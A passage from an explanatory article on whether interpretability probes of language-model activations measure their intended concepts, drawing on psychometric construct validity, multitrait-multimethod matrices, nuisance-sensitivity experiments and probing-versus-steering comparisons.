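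A dominant coordinate can make a covariance-matched baseline useless. In the Qwen model Reblitz-Richardson studied, nearly all random directions drawn from this baseline pointed along the dominant coordinate. The 95th percentile of the cosine between pairs of them was 0.995, so almost any direction would look typical by comparison. Standardising each coordinate first raised the effective number of dimensions from 1.0 to 39.

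Before concluding that a concept is absent, a researcher also needs a positive control, a case where the measure should give a high reading. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a direction lay within a space spanned by three moral concepts, at the token just before OLMo-3-7B's reply. Known moral directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47. A random direction was expected to score about 0.45, and the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for refusal at that token would therefore not be evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality, because the measure did not distinguish known moral directions from random ones there.

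### What do the network's layers add?

Another baseline is the same network before training. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that interpretability researchers should study training, notes that two popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Wilam found that a linear probe on untrained OpenCoder distinguished set A from set B with a median accuracy of 65%, where chance is 50%. The median was 99.8% at the first training checkpoint, and only the increase from 65% is evidence of something the model learned.

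The words themselves can also account for part of a reading. Hollowell built emotion directions from Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed vectors assigned to tokens before the first layer runs. The main axis of these directions had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. For arousal, or how activated an emotion is, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Much of the pleasantness structure was therefore already in the embeddings, so the claim that processing through the layers made the structure visible is better supported for arousal than for pleasantness.

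The same pattern held across the six Gemma 2 models in Hollowell's *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026). Correlations with pleasantness ranged from 0.48 to 0.51 in the embeddings and from 0.71 to 0.78 in the layers chosen for analysis. Correlations with arousal ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 in the embeddings and from 0.36 to 0.67 in those layers.

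## How would a multitrait-multimethod study test a concept probe?

In a multitrait-multimethod study, researchers measure several concepts with several methods, then check whether scores for the same concept from different methods agree more than scores for different concepts from the same method. Psychologists designed these studies to find out what a test measures when there is no perfect standard to compare it with. For concept probes, the concepts could be anger and deception, and the methods could be readouts such as the mean and the maximum. If texts' mean anger scores correlated more strongly with their mean deception scores than with their maximum anger scores, the choice of readout would be affecting the scores more than the choice of concept.

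### What construct validity means

A probe with a high AUROC reproduces its labels, but the labels are usually a proxy for the concept it is meant to measure. McKenzie and colleagues applied the label "high stakes" when GPT-4o gave a rating of 8 or more, but that rating doesn't define high stakes. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the same problem in psychology and argues that researchers need to investigate construct validity whenever no available standard fully defines the attribute they want to measure.

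The evidence then comes from a pattern of results. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam, at 0.45 with friends' ratings of their tenseness, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. The correlation with sweating could also arise if the test measured academic ambition, but correlations near zero with social class and career aims make that unlikely. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of expected relations a nomological network. For a deception probe, it might include scores rising when a model has a reason to lie and does so, but not just because a reply is longer.

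A very close match between a probe and its labels can be a sign that the probe is measuring something other than the concept. Cronbach and Meehl would distrust an intelligence question that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because children of different ages should overlap in intelligence. Similarly, a probe for academic tone that perfectly separates research abstracts from Reddit posts may be detecting the source, since some Reddit posts sound academic.

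Cronbach and Meehl also show how to put limits on the share of a score's variance that reflects the concept. Suppose an anger probe's scores correlate at 0.40 with the number of exclamation marks, and the researcher defines anger as independent of punctuation. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the scores' reliable variance is irrelevant to anger, so at most 84% reflects it. If the scores also correlate at 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant measure of anger, a tentative lower limit is 0.60² = 36%. This limit is tentative because both measures might also reflect something other than anger.

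*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) describes two ways a score can go wrong. It can leave out part of the concept, as a last-token score might leave out deception that occurs early in a reply. It can also vary for reasons unrelated to the concept, as a maximum does when texts differ in length, and one readout can have both faults. Messick treats validity as a property of a score's interpretation, not of the test itself. This suits probes because the same score might support "this text expresses anger" without supporting "this model is angry".

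### Does the concept have to exist in the network?

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defines validity by how a score relates to other measurements. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) objects that this confuses evidence for validity with validity itself. On their account, a test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

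In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom shows that an instrument's readings can correlate with an attribute the instrument doesn't measure. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning might correlate perfectly, since both depend on the size and distance of the same discharge, but a microphone doesn't measure brightness. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but bathroom scales don't measure height. Similarly, if deceptive replies in one set of texts are always evasive, a probe could track deception perfectly there while measuring only evasiveness.

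This account demands more for some claims than for others. If a researcher claims that a probe measures anger expressed in a text, they can rewrite the text to remove the anger and see whether the score falls. If they claim that the model intends to deceive, they first have to say what in the network would count as that intention. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers this requirement too strong for broad capabilities such as reasoning. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms for narrow tasks and concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but much less for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account, and notes that researchers can test one language model on many more tasks than one person would be willing to complete.

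The two accounts can lead to the same experiments. Borsboom accepts that correlations can be evidence of a causal link, and Cronbach and Meehl regard an experimental intervention as stronger evidence than repeating a test. A multitrait-multimethod study can therefore support a causal claim or count against it, but it can't establish the claim by itself.

### Reliability, convergent evidence and discriminant evidence

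Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned these ideas into a procedure in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because people's scores depend on both. A questionnaire about honesty, for example, also measures a general tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests. Variation in scores that comes from the method is called method variance.

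Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones, with many cases in between. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same concept. Discriminant evidence is low correlation with measures of other concepts. It is always incomplete, because a researcher can compare an anger probe with probes for fear and deception but not with probes for every other concept.

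Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1934 study of schoolchildren that show how large method variance can be. When classmates rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, the ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78. Their ratings of a trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The word-association test was noisy, but correcting for noise raises these figures only to about 0.2 to 0.3. The ratings mostly reflected whether classmates thought well of a child in general.

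Pooling rules can produce method variance too. In the toy model of token scores, suppose half the texts have 100 tokens and half have 10,000. Neither anger nor deception occurs in any of them, and the two probes' noise is independent. The maximum anger and deception scores both tend to be higher for the longer texts, which alone makes them correlate at about 0.77. The mean scores don't correlate.

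### Building the matrix

A researcher could build a matrix for probes as follows:

1. Choose at least two concepts, preferably including some that should be unrelated.
2. Choose at least two readouts for each concept.
3. Score every text with every combination of concept and readout. Scoring only the anger texts for anger and the deception texts for deception would make it impossible to correlate the concepts.
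4. Estimate each score's reliability. Running the same probe on the same text twice normally gives the same number, so something minor has to change. The researcher could retrain the probe on a fresh sample of examples, or score a light paraphrase of each text.
5. Correlate all the scores across the texts.

The choice of texts affects every correlation. If the angry texts are mostly deceptive, anger and deception will correlate even when both are measured perfectly. Writing equal numbers of angry and calm texts, half of each deceptive and half honest, removes that correlation. Campbell and Fiske warn that too narrow a range of cases lowers correlations. Using only extreme cases raises them, so a test set with no moderately angry texts would make the readouts appear to agree more than they would in ordinary use.

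Suppose the study covers anger and deception, each read by the mean and the maximum, and that every score has the same composition: 45% of its variance comes from the concept, 45% from the readout and 10% from noise. Anger and deception correlate at 1/3, and for now, the influences of the two readouts are independent. The matrix would then look like this, with reliabilities on the diagonal:

| | Anger, mean | Deception, mean | Anger, maximum | Deception, maximum |
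|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, mean | 0.90 | | | |
| Deception, mean | 0.60 | 0.90 | | |
| Anger, maximum | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.90 | |
| Deception, maximum | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for reading such a matrix:

| Criterion | Comparison in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different readouts of the same concept should clearly correlate. | 0.45 against 0 | Pass |
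| They should correlate more than scores that differ in both concept and readout. | 0.45 against 0.15 | Pass |
| They should correlate more than scores for different concepts from the same readout. | 0.45 against 0.60 | Fail |
| The concepts should show the same pattern of correlations whichever readouts produce the scores. | Only one pair of concepts | Needs a third concept |

To check the pattern of correlations, the researcher could add fear as a third concept, which might correlate at 2/3 with anger and at 0 with deception. Within one readout, the correlations would be 0.75 for anger and fear, 0.60 for anger and deception, and 0.45 for deception and fear. Across readouts, the same pairs would correlate at 0.30, 0.15 and 0. The matrix would pass because the pairs rank in the same order within and across readouts.

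The failure means that a text's mean anger score predicts its mean deception score better than it predicts its maximum anger score. A researcher who looked only at the means might conclude that anger and deception are closely linked, with a correlation of 0.60 instead of the true 0.33. Campbell and Fiske describe how this can appear to confirm a theory. Suppose a theory predicts that anger correlates with deception but not with sadness. If the researcher reads anger and deception with the mean and sadness with the maximum, the shared readout alone could produce the predicted result.

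If the researcher averaged enough repeated readings to remove all the noise, the three correlations would rise to 0.50, 0.67 and 0.17, but the same criterion would still fail. Using 1,000 texts would make the correlations more precise, with standard errors of about 0.02, but it wouldn't fix the failure either.

### The factor model behind the numbers

The correlations come from a simple factor model, in which each score is a weighted sum of hidden variables:

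score = √c · concept + √m · readout + √e · noise

The variables all have a variance of 1, and the shares c, m and e add up to 1. In the example, c and m are 0.45 and e is 0.10. The concept, readout and noise variables don't correlate with one another. If the two concepts correlate at ρ and the readout variables correlate at r, then:

| Pair of scores | Correlation | In the example (ρ = 1/3, r = 0) |
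|---|---|---|
| Same concept, same readout (reliability) | c + m | 0.90 |
| Same concept, different readouts | c + m·r | 0.45 |
| Different concepts, same readout | c·ρ + m | 0.60 |
| Different concepts, different readouts | c·ρ + m·r | 0.15 |

Scores for the same concept correlate more than scores from the same readout only if

c(1 − ρ) > m(1 − r).

If the readouts are independent and the concepts correlate at 1/3, the concept would have to account for more than 1.5 times as much variance as the readout.

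The four correlations in the matrix don't determine c, m, ρ and r, because one of the four equations follows from the other three. The researcher has to add an assumption, usually that the methods are independent (r = 0). The readout's share is then 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45, and the concept's share is 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. These shares are wrong if the readouts overlap.

### Why agreement between the mean and the maximum proves little

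The mean and the maximum aren't independent. Both usually use the same activations from the same layer, and researchers often apply them to the same direction, fitted to the same labels. If that overlap makes the readout variables correlate at 0.8 instead of 0, the matrix changes:

| Pair of scores | Independent readouts | Overlapping readouts |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept, different readouts | 0.45 | 0.81 |
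| Different concepts, same readout | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Different concepts, different readouts | 0.15 | 0.51 |

The anger scores now correlate at 0.81, higher than either comparison value, so the matrix no longer fails. Yet the concept still accounts for only 45% of each score. A researcher who assumed the readouts were independent would calculate 81%.

Campbell and Fiske anticipated part of this problem. When methods overlap, they recommend measuring how far the same-concept correlation exceeds the correlation between scores that differ in both concept and method. That gap is 0.30 in both columns, so it correctly shows that the concept's contribution hasn't changed.

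The gap does not rule out a flaw in the direction itself. Suppose the angry training texts contained a lot of swearing, so that 25% of each anger score comes from anger and 20% from swearing, and the deception probe has a similar flaw involving an unrelated feature. With independent readouts and concepts that correlate at 0.6, this produces exactly the original matrix of 0.45, 0.60 and 0.15. Both readouts of the anger direction respond to swearing and the deception probe doesn't, so the matrix can't distinguish swearing from anger. A new method with a 45% anger share and no sensitivity to swearing could expose the flaw. It would correlate with the anger scores at only about 0.34, compared with 0.45 if the full 45% of each anger score came from anger.

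Agreement between pooling rules that share a direction is therefore closer to reliability than to convergent evidence. It shows that a result doesn't depend on how the researcher combined the tokens, but it provides little evidence about whether the direction represents anger. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, make a related point about measuring social concepts with text embeddings. Even if some coordinates contained only the intended concept, a particular function of them, such as cosine similarity, might not be the right measure.

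The overlap also limits the gain from averaging readouts. Averaging two independent readouts would raise the concept's share of the variance from 45% to 62%, but averaging two that overlap at 0.8 would raise it only to 50%.

### What would count as a different method?

A second method is most informative when it doesn't share the first method's likely flaws. These are some options for checking a mean-pooled probe:

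| Second method | What it shares with the probe | What agreement would add |
|---|---|---|
| The same probe, retrained on new examples | Everything except the training sample | The score is repeatable. |
| The maximum along the same direction | Activations, layer, labels and direction | The result doesn't depend on this choice of pooling. |
| A probe with different labels at another layer | The network and the test texts | The result doesn't come from one labelling scheme or layer. |
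| A feature from a sparse autoencoder | The activations, and possibly the labels used to choose the feature | A similar feature emerges without concept labels. |
| Human or model ratings of behaviour | The texts, and possibly the source of the labels | The score tracks something outside the activations. |
| Steering | The direction | The direction can influence the output. |

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features. Its training uses no concept labels, so it won't learn "swearing means anger" from a flawed set of anger examples. But the researcher still has to decide which feature represents anger, and choosing the one that best predicts the original labels would bring back some of their flaws.

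Ratings of behaviour are the most independent option if they come from a different source than the training labels. If GPT-4o labelled the training texts and then rated the test texts, the probe and the ratings could share its mistakes. For concepts such as deception, a rater who sees only the text may also miss a lie, and a probe would be most useful in those cases. Researchers can address this by setting up situations where they know the truth, for example by giving the model a fact and a reason to hide it.

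Steering doesn't fit directly into a table of correlations, because it produces an effect for each direction instead of a score for each text. It can have its own table, with a row for each steered direction and a column for each concept that a judge rates in the output. Adding the anger direction should change the anger rating more than the deception rating, and adding the deception direction should do the reverse. This pattern would show that activations along the directions affect behaviour, but not that the concept causes the probe's score. To test whether it does, a researcher has to change the concept and measure the score.

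Martorell and Bianchi come closest to a multitrait-multimethod study of concept probes. To check their four emotion-related probes, they steered eight models along each direction and had another model judge pairs of responses. The judge identified which response had been steered towards the concept's high end in a median of 82% of cases, where chance is 50%. They also told the models to respond as happily or as sadly as possible, then removed the instruction and scored the responses. The scores moved in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept.

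That second result is evidence that changing the concept changes the score, but the methods overlap because Martorell and Bianchi had trained the probes on responses to similar instructions. A probe that detected exaggerated, acted happiness would also pass. In the steering test, the judge compared responses only on the steered concept, which provides convergent but not discriminant evidence. Asking the judge about the other three concepts as well would provide both.

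Their comparison with the models' ratings of their own states does include discriminant evidence, but the results are poor. Each rating should correlate most strongly with the probe for the same concept. This happened in only 9 of the 32 combinations, and picking one of the four probes at random would give 8. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the happiness rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the happiness probe. Across all the combinations, however, the ratings were somewhat more strongly associated with the matching probe than they would be if the probes were shuffled among the concepts.

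The readout affected the convergent evidence too. When Martorell and Bianchi averaged a probe over the response before the rating question, its association with the rating was between 0.02 and 0.11, depending on the concept. When they read the probe at the single token where the model was about to give its rating, the association was between 0.09 and 0.33. To check whether the increase came from using one token instead of an average, they read the same position after an ordinary message and found associations close to zero, so the question itself made the difference. But the stronger agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because they calculated the rating from the model's output at the same token where they read the probe.

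If two genuinely different methods disagree, the matrix doesn't show why. Campbell and Fiske list three possibilities: neither method measures the concept well, only one does, or the concept is several things that different methods pick up. They also point out that variance one researcher attributes to the method may be the trait another wants to study. A maximum and a mean might disagree because the maximum measures whether anger occurs at all, while the mean measures how much of the text is angry.

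### Existing matrices in AI research

Researchers have already applied the matrix to interpretability tools, though to answer other questions. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) treated an explanation's faithfulness and readability as the traits. Faithfulness was how much the network's output changed when the researchers altered a concept in its activations, and readability was how easily people could understand the concept. The main tests used individual neurons and sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a very small language model.

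Li and colleagues dropped four measures that gave inconsistent results when they repeated the measurement or changed the data. Among the rest, measures of faithfulness had rank correlations of about 0.5 with one another and 0.0 to 0.3 with measures of readability. This is the pattern Campbell and Fiske would hope for. However, faithfulness measures agreed more when they used the same method to alter the concept or to calculate the change in output, which is a sign of method variance. These results concern ways of judging explanations, so they don't show whether any particular concept score measures its concept.

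Two recent studies apply the method to whole models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checks whether 56 benchmarks rank models more similarly when they supposedly measure the same ability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two personality questionnaires. With 25 models, a correlation of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.16, so a study that small can't reliably distinguish 0.45 from 0.60. A study of probes can avoid this problem by using thousands of texts.

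Mechanistic Validity, an online framework for judging interpretability claims, includes a *Case Study* of probing. The case study rates the claim that a network represents a concept as only "Proposed" if the sole evidence is a successful probe. Interventions along the probe's direction can raise the rating to "Causally suggestive", and adding control tasks and agreement with other methods can raise it to "Mechanistically supported". Its multitrait-multimethod matrix for standard probing is empty because researchers usually apply one method to one concept at a time. This fairly describes standard practice, but Martorell and Bianchi have since filled in some of the cells.

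The framework's rule for choosing methods also argues against relying on pooling rules. Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026) requires methods that rest on different kinds of evidence and don't share major assumptions. It rejects pairing an ablation that sets a component's activation to zero with one that sets it to its average, because both intervene on the network in a similar way. The mean and maximum of one probe's scores would surely fail this requirement too.

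One formula on that page is too lenient, however. It requires the same-concept correlation to exceed only the correlation between scores that differ in both concept and method. The sentence explaining it uses a stricter test, in which the same-concept correlation must exceed the correlation between different concepts measured by the same method. The worked example satisfies the formula (0.45 against 0.15) but fails the stricter test (0.45 against 0.60). According to the framework's overview of measurement, scores for the same concept from different methods should correlate most, followed by scores for different concepts from the same method, and then scores that share neither.

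As of December 2026, no published study appears to cross several concepts with several readout statistics in one matrix. PoolBench has most of what such a study needs, but it reports only how well each concept's probe separates that concept's own passages. Scoring every passage with every probe would produce the missing correlations without any new labels. These would show how much of a score comes from the pooling rule, and whether that amount differs between rules such as the mean and the maximum. The researcher would have to correlate scores within each source of text as well as across all sources, because research abstracts and Reddit posts differ in so many ways that probes for unrelated concepts could agree just by distinguishing the two.

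Such a matrix would still use one set of labels per concept, so it couldn't reveal a flaw like the swearing in the anger example. Finding such a flaw requires either an independent method or an experiment that changes a suspected nuisance variable and measures the score, as Klein does. The results would also apply only to the texts and models studied, because the relation between a score and its concept may differ in others.

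## Can an accurate probe measure the wrong thing?

Yes, a probe can rank every text correctly by its concept while its score also responds to another attribute that often occurs with the concept. A probe can also measure its concept well by reading a direction that the network does not use. Either problem can be present even when different readout statistics agree.

### Two perfect scores

Klein gives a short proof that decodability can't distinguish a pure score from a mixed one. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises the service. Let N be 1 if the review praises the food and 0 if it criticises the food. N is a nuisance here, an attribute distinct from the target that may be correlated with it. Now compare two scores:

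s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, with 0 < α < 1

Under s₂, every review that praises the service scores at least 1, and every review that criticises it scores at most α, which is below 1. Both scores therefore rank all the positive reviews above all the negative ones, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if the opinion of the food changes and the opinion of the service doesn't, s₁ stays the same and s₂ moves by α. These are the scores for α = 0.8:

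| Review | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.8 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

Any threshold between 0.8 and 1 makes s₂ classify every review correctly, so you can't detect the mixture from accuracy either. The error appears when you compare scores. Two reviews that both praise the service can differ by 0.8, while a review with good service and bad food differs by only 0.2 from one with bad service and good food. A researcher who used s₂ to track a restaurant's service over time could mistake worse food from a new chef for a decline in service.

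### Editing only the nuisance

To test whether real probes behave like s₂, Klein gathered discriminant evidence from text edits meant to change only the nuisance. The restaurant reviews came with human rewrites that changed the opinion of the food. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. In Amazon reviews, it added or removed negation (for example, replacing "doesn't work" with "fails") or references to the writer.

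Two language models then judged whether the edit in each pair of texts left the target unchanged, and Klein kept only the edits that both accepted. Placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, showed how far a small rewrite moves a score when neither the target nor the nuisance changes.

Klein built 70 probes on mean-pooled activations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, by combining seven layers with ten estimators, including the difference of means and logistic regression. In the training texts, the target and the nuisance matched 90% of the time, so most reviews that praised the service also praised the food. This is close to the natural rate in the biographies, where 85% of surgeons are men and 91% of nurses are women.

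Klein's measure of nuisance sensitivity is

average change in score after a nuisance edit / average gap in score between the two target classes

For s₂, this equals α if the gap comes from texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. The table gives the range across probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target | Nuisance | Edits that both judges accepted | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
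|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 41% | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 93% | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 58% | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 68% | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

For the most sensitive of these restaurant probes, changing a review's opinion of the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way from one service class to the other. The median placebo edit moved scores by only 0.01 to 0.06, although the placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites of the restaurant reviews. The figures for those reviews also depend on which edits are included. Without the judges' filter, some probes had sensitivities above 1, but the ranking of the probes stayed much the same.

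AUROC could not be used to identify the probes that were less sensitive to the nuisance. Among competitive probes, its rank correlation with nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 in one setting to +0.38 in another. Testing only the response to the target would not have identified them either. Every restaurant probe within 0.01 of the best AUROC responded strongly when an edit changed the opinion of the service, by 0.84 to 1.19 of the class gap. But these probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89 across both models and all training conditions.

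In an additional test, Klein trained toxicity probes on online comments in which toxicity usually went together with a mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.94 on similar data. Klein then compared harmless comments that mentioned these groups with toxic comments that mentioned neither. Here the best probes had AUROCs between 0.29 and 0.43, so they usually gave the harmless comment the higher toxicity score.

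### Where the nuisance comes from

The training texts cause most of the problem. With the same artificial correlation in training, probes relied more on first-person wording (median sensitivity 0.12 to 0.17) than on negation (0.05 or 0.06). If they picked up whatever normally accompanies negative opinions, they should have relied more on negation. In ordinary Amazon reviews, negation is about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, while first-person wording is about equally common in both.

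When Klein made the target and the nuisance independent in training, the average shift nearly disappeared for the biographies and both kinds of Amazon edit, staying within 0.08 of zero. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it still ranged from 0.02 to 0.28.

An average shift can be near zero because large shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For the restaurant probes in Qwen, the median average shift was 0.07, but the median size of the individual shifts was 0.25. This may be partly because the directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine similarity between 0.65 and 0.83, so a change in the opinion of the food also moves activations along the service direction. Balancing the training texts can't remove this overlap, because it exists in the network's activations.

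### Does another pooling rule help?

Klein repeated the Qwen experiments with the last token instead of the mean. The ranges below cover all probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC, so some are slightly wider than those above. The default probe has the highest AUROC on development data, averaged over three training samples.

| Nuisance | Range, mean | Range, last token | Default probe, mean | Default probe, last token |
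|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.46–0.89 | 0.51–0.76 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.10–0.74 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.01–0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| First person | 0.11–0.25 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.17 | 0.09 |

Using the last-token readout instead of the mean roughly halved the default probe's sensitivity to first-person wording but raised its sensitivity to gender by about 40%. Accurate restaurant probes were highly sensitive to food with both readouts, so the mean and last-token scores for a review's service could agree closely because both partly measure its food.

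Choosing probes differently helped more. Klein measured AUROC only on texts where the target and nuisance disagreed, such as reviews with good service and bad food, and picked the probe that did best. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, this lowered sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 and AUROC by 0.012. Klein also fitted probes after removing the directions that separated nuisance classes in the training data. Adding these probes to the candidates lowered sensitivity to 0.34 for the restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.03 for the biographies, and reduced AUROC by less than 0.01.

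This method needs nuisance labels but no edited texts, and it protects only against nuisances that have been labeled. It must also require the probe to do well on ordinary texts, because a score of −N would rank the conflicting texts perfectly without measuring the target.

### Probes trained without the concept

*Probing the Probes* demonstrates a similar problem in an image-recognition network, ResNet-50, without naming the nuisance in advance. For each of 148 objects, such as a horse, the procedure was:

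1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Collect 50 horse-free images that this probe mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a second probe to separate those mistakes from other horse-free images.
4. Test both probes on new images with and without horses.

The second probe was trained on data with no horses, yet probes of this kind averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

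This does not mean that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from irrelevant scenery. The horse probe might misclassify a picture of a cow because legs and fur are legitimate though incomplete evidence of a horse. But visualisations suggest that scenery played a part. The car probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the building probe to the upper corners of images, perhaps as a sign of open sky.

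In a more direct test, replacing the backgrounds lowered the ordinary probes' accuracy from 83% to 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The altered pictures may have been unnatural inputs for the network, which could explain some of the drop. But probes trained to match the objects' outlines fell only from 63% to 59% on the same pictures, so some information about the objects remained. Pooling again made little difference. Summing each activation channel over all positions, which is equivalent to mean pooling, raised accuracy on the altered pictures only from 55% to 57%.

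### Can probes separate concepts that occur together?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with four known attributes: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. This let them control how strongly two attributes, such as positive sentiment and science, were correlated in the training data. They then measured how closely probe scores and sparse autoencoder features tracked each attribute in two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

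Probes did better than the sparse autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9, although the probes' performance was steady only up to about 0.5 and then declined. Klein's results are broadly consistent with this at a correlation of 0.4, where the target and nuisance matched in 70% of training texts. Sensitivity stayed below 0.15 in the biographies and product reviews. The restaurant reviews were again the exception, with sensitivities from 0.15 to 0.54 in Qwen.

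A typical sparse autoencoder feature responded to only one attribute, but an attribute was usually spread over several features, and a probe needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. A single feature can therefore ignore other attributes, as discriminant evidence requires, and still leave out much of its concept.

### Why readouts cannot show that the network uses a concept

The evidence so far concerns what a score tracks in the input. Readouts from a single layer, however many there are, can't establish that the network uses a direction, because that depends on the computation after that layer.

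To see why, take a language model and a probe direction w of length 1 at layer 20. Make a copy of the model that changes each layer-20 activation before layer 21 receives it:

a′ = a − (w·a)w

This removes whatever the probe reads. But the change comes after the layer 20 activations are computed, so on any given text those activations are identical in the original and the copy. The mean, maximum and last-token scores, and all other functions of those activations, are therefore identical too. However many readouts agree in the original, they agree equally well in the copy, even though nothing after layer 20 of the copy can use the component along w. Readouts from later layers might reveal the change, but the same argument then applies to a copy altered after the last layer the researcher reads.

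The copy differs from the original only in how it uses the activations, so a researcher has to compare the two networks' outputs to tell them apart. Removing a component this way is called ablation, the counterpart of steering.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe's prediction of causal direction with the model's yes-or-no answer from the same run. It argues that models can encode the causal direction without expressing it in their answers.

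### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested three models and found that the direction that best detected truthfulness or sentiment was never the one that best steered it. Repeating the comparison at ten depths per model gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

The paper compares a continuous family of directions:

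w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for that variation, while a very large λ gives the plain difference of means, μ₁ − μ₀. To make the steering comparison fair, the paper adjusted each direction's strength so that all directions changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

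A substantial correction gave the best detection, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. But steering worked best with directions closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and the concept raises the first by 1 and leaves the second alone. Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they share most of their noise. A good probe subtracts the second coordinate to cancel that noise:

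| | Difference of means | Best linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (1, −0.9) |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Share of a unit push that goes along the concept's axis | 1 | 0.74 |

The second coordinate contains no information about the concept by itself, but it helps the probe read the concept through noise. Steering with the probe's direction therefore spends part of the push on that coordinate, which doesn't change the concept. The paper's actual probes were much further from the difference of means, with cosine similarities of 0.25 to 0.46.

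The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means, but an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the probe and the steering test used the same texts. In every model and for both concepts, the best steering direction was still closer to the difference of means than the best probe direction was.

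### A date the network needs, in a direction it doesn't

A language model asked for the number of days between March 15th and June 22nd must use both dates. In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) tested whether the model gets the dates from the directions that a probe finds. Their probe for the day of the year in Gemma 2 2B explained 98% of the variance of its target at the layer they tested. They then removed either the probe's directions or a four-dimensional subspace found by searching for what the model's answers depended on.

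| Removed from the activations | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| The probe's directions | Down 0.6 percentage points |
| The four directions found by the search | Down from 42% to 0% |
| Random directions | Almost none |

The average angle between the two sets of directions was 88°, about what Fadnavis and colleagues would expect for two random sets. They found similar results in four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. A probe on an untrained network also explained 96% of the variance in dates, so a probe can explain this much even when the network has learned nothing about calendars.

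The experiment shows that the model does not depend on the probe's particular directions. The model's answer still depends on the dates, so they must reach the later layers by another route, perhaps through directions that carry the same information in a different form.

The search looked for directions with a large effect on the answers, so it might have found ones whose removal damages the model in general. Fadnavis and colleagues checked this with 240 prompts unrelated to calendars, where the average drop was less than a twelfth as large. Their description of the search also appears to contain a mistake. As written, the search minimises the model's error with the directions removed, which would find directions that can be removed harmlessly instead of essential ones.

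### When a probe direction does matter

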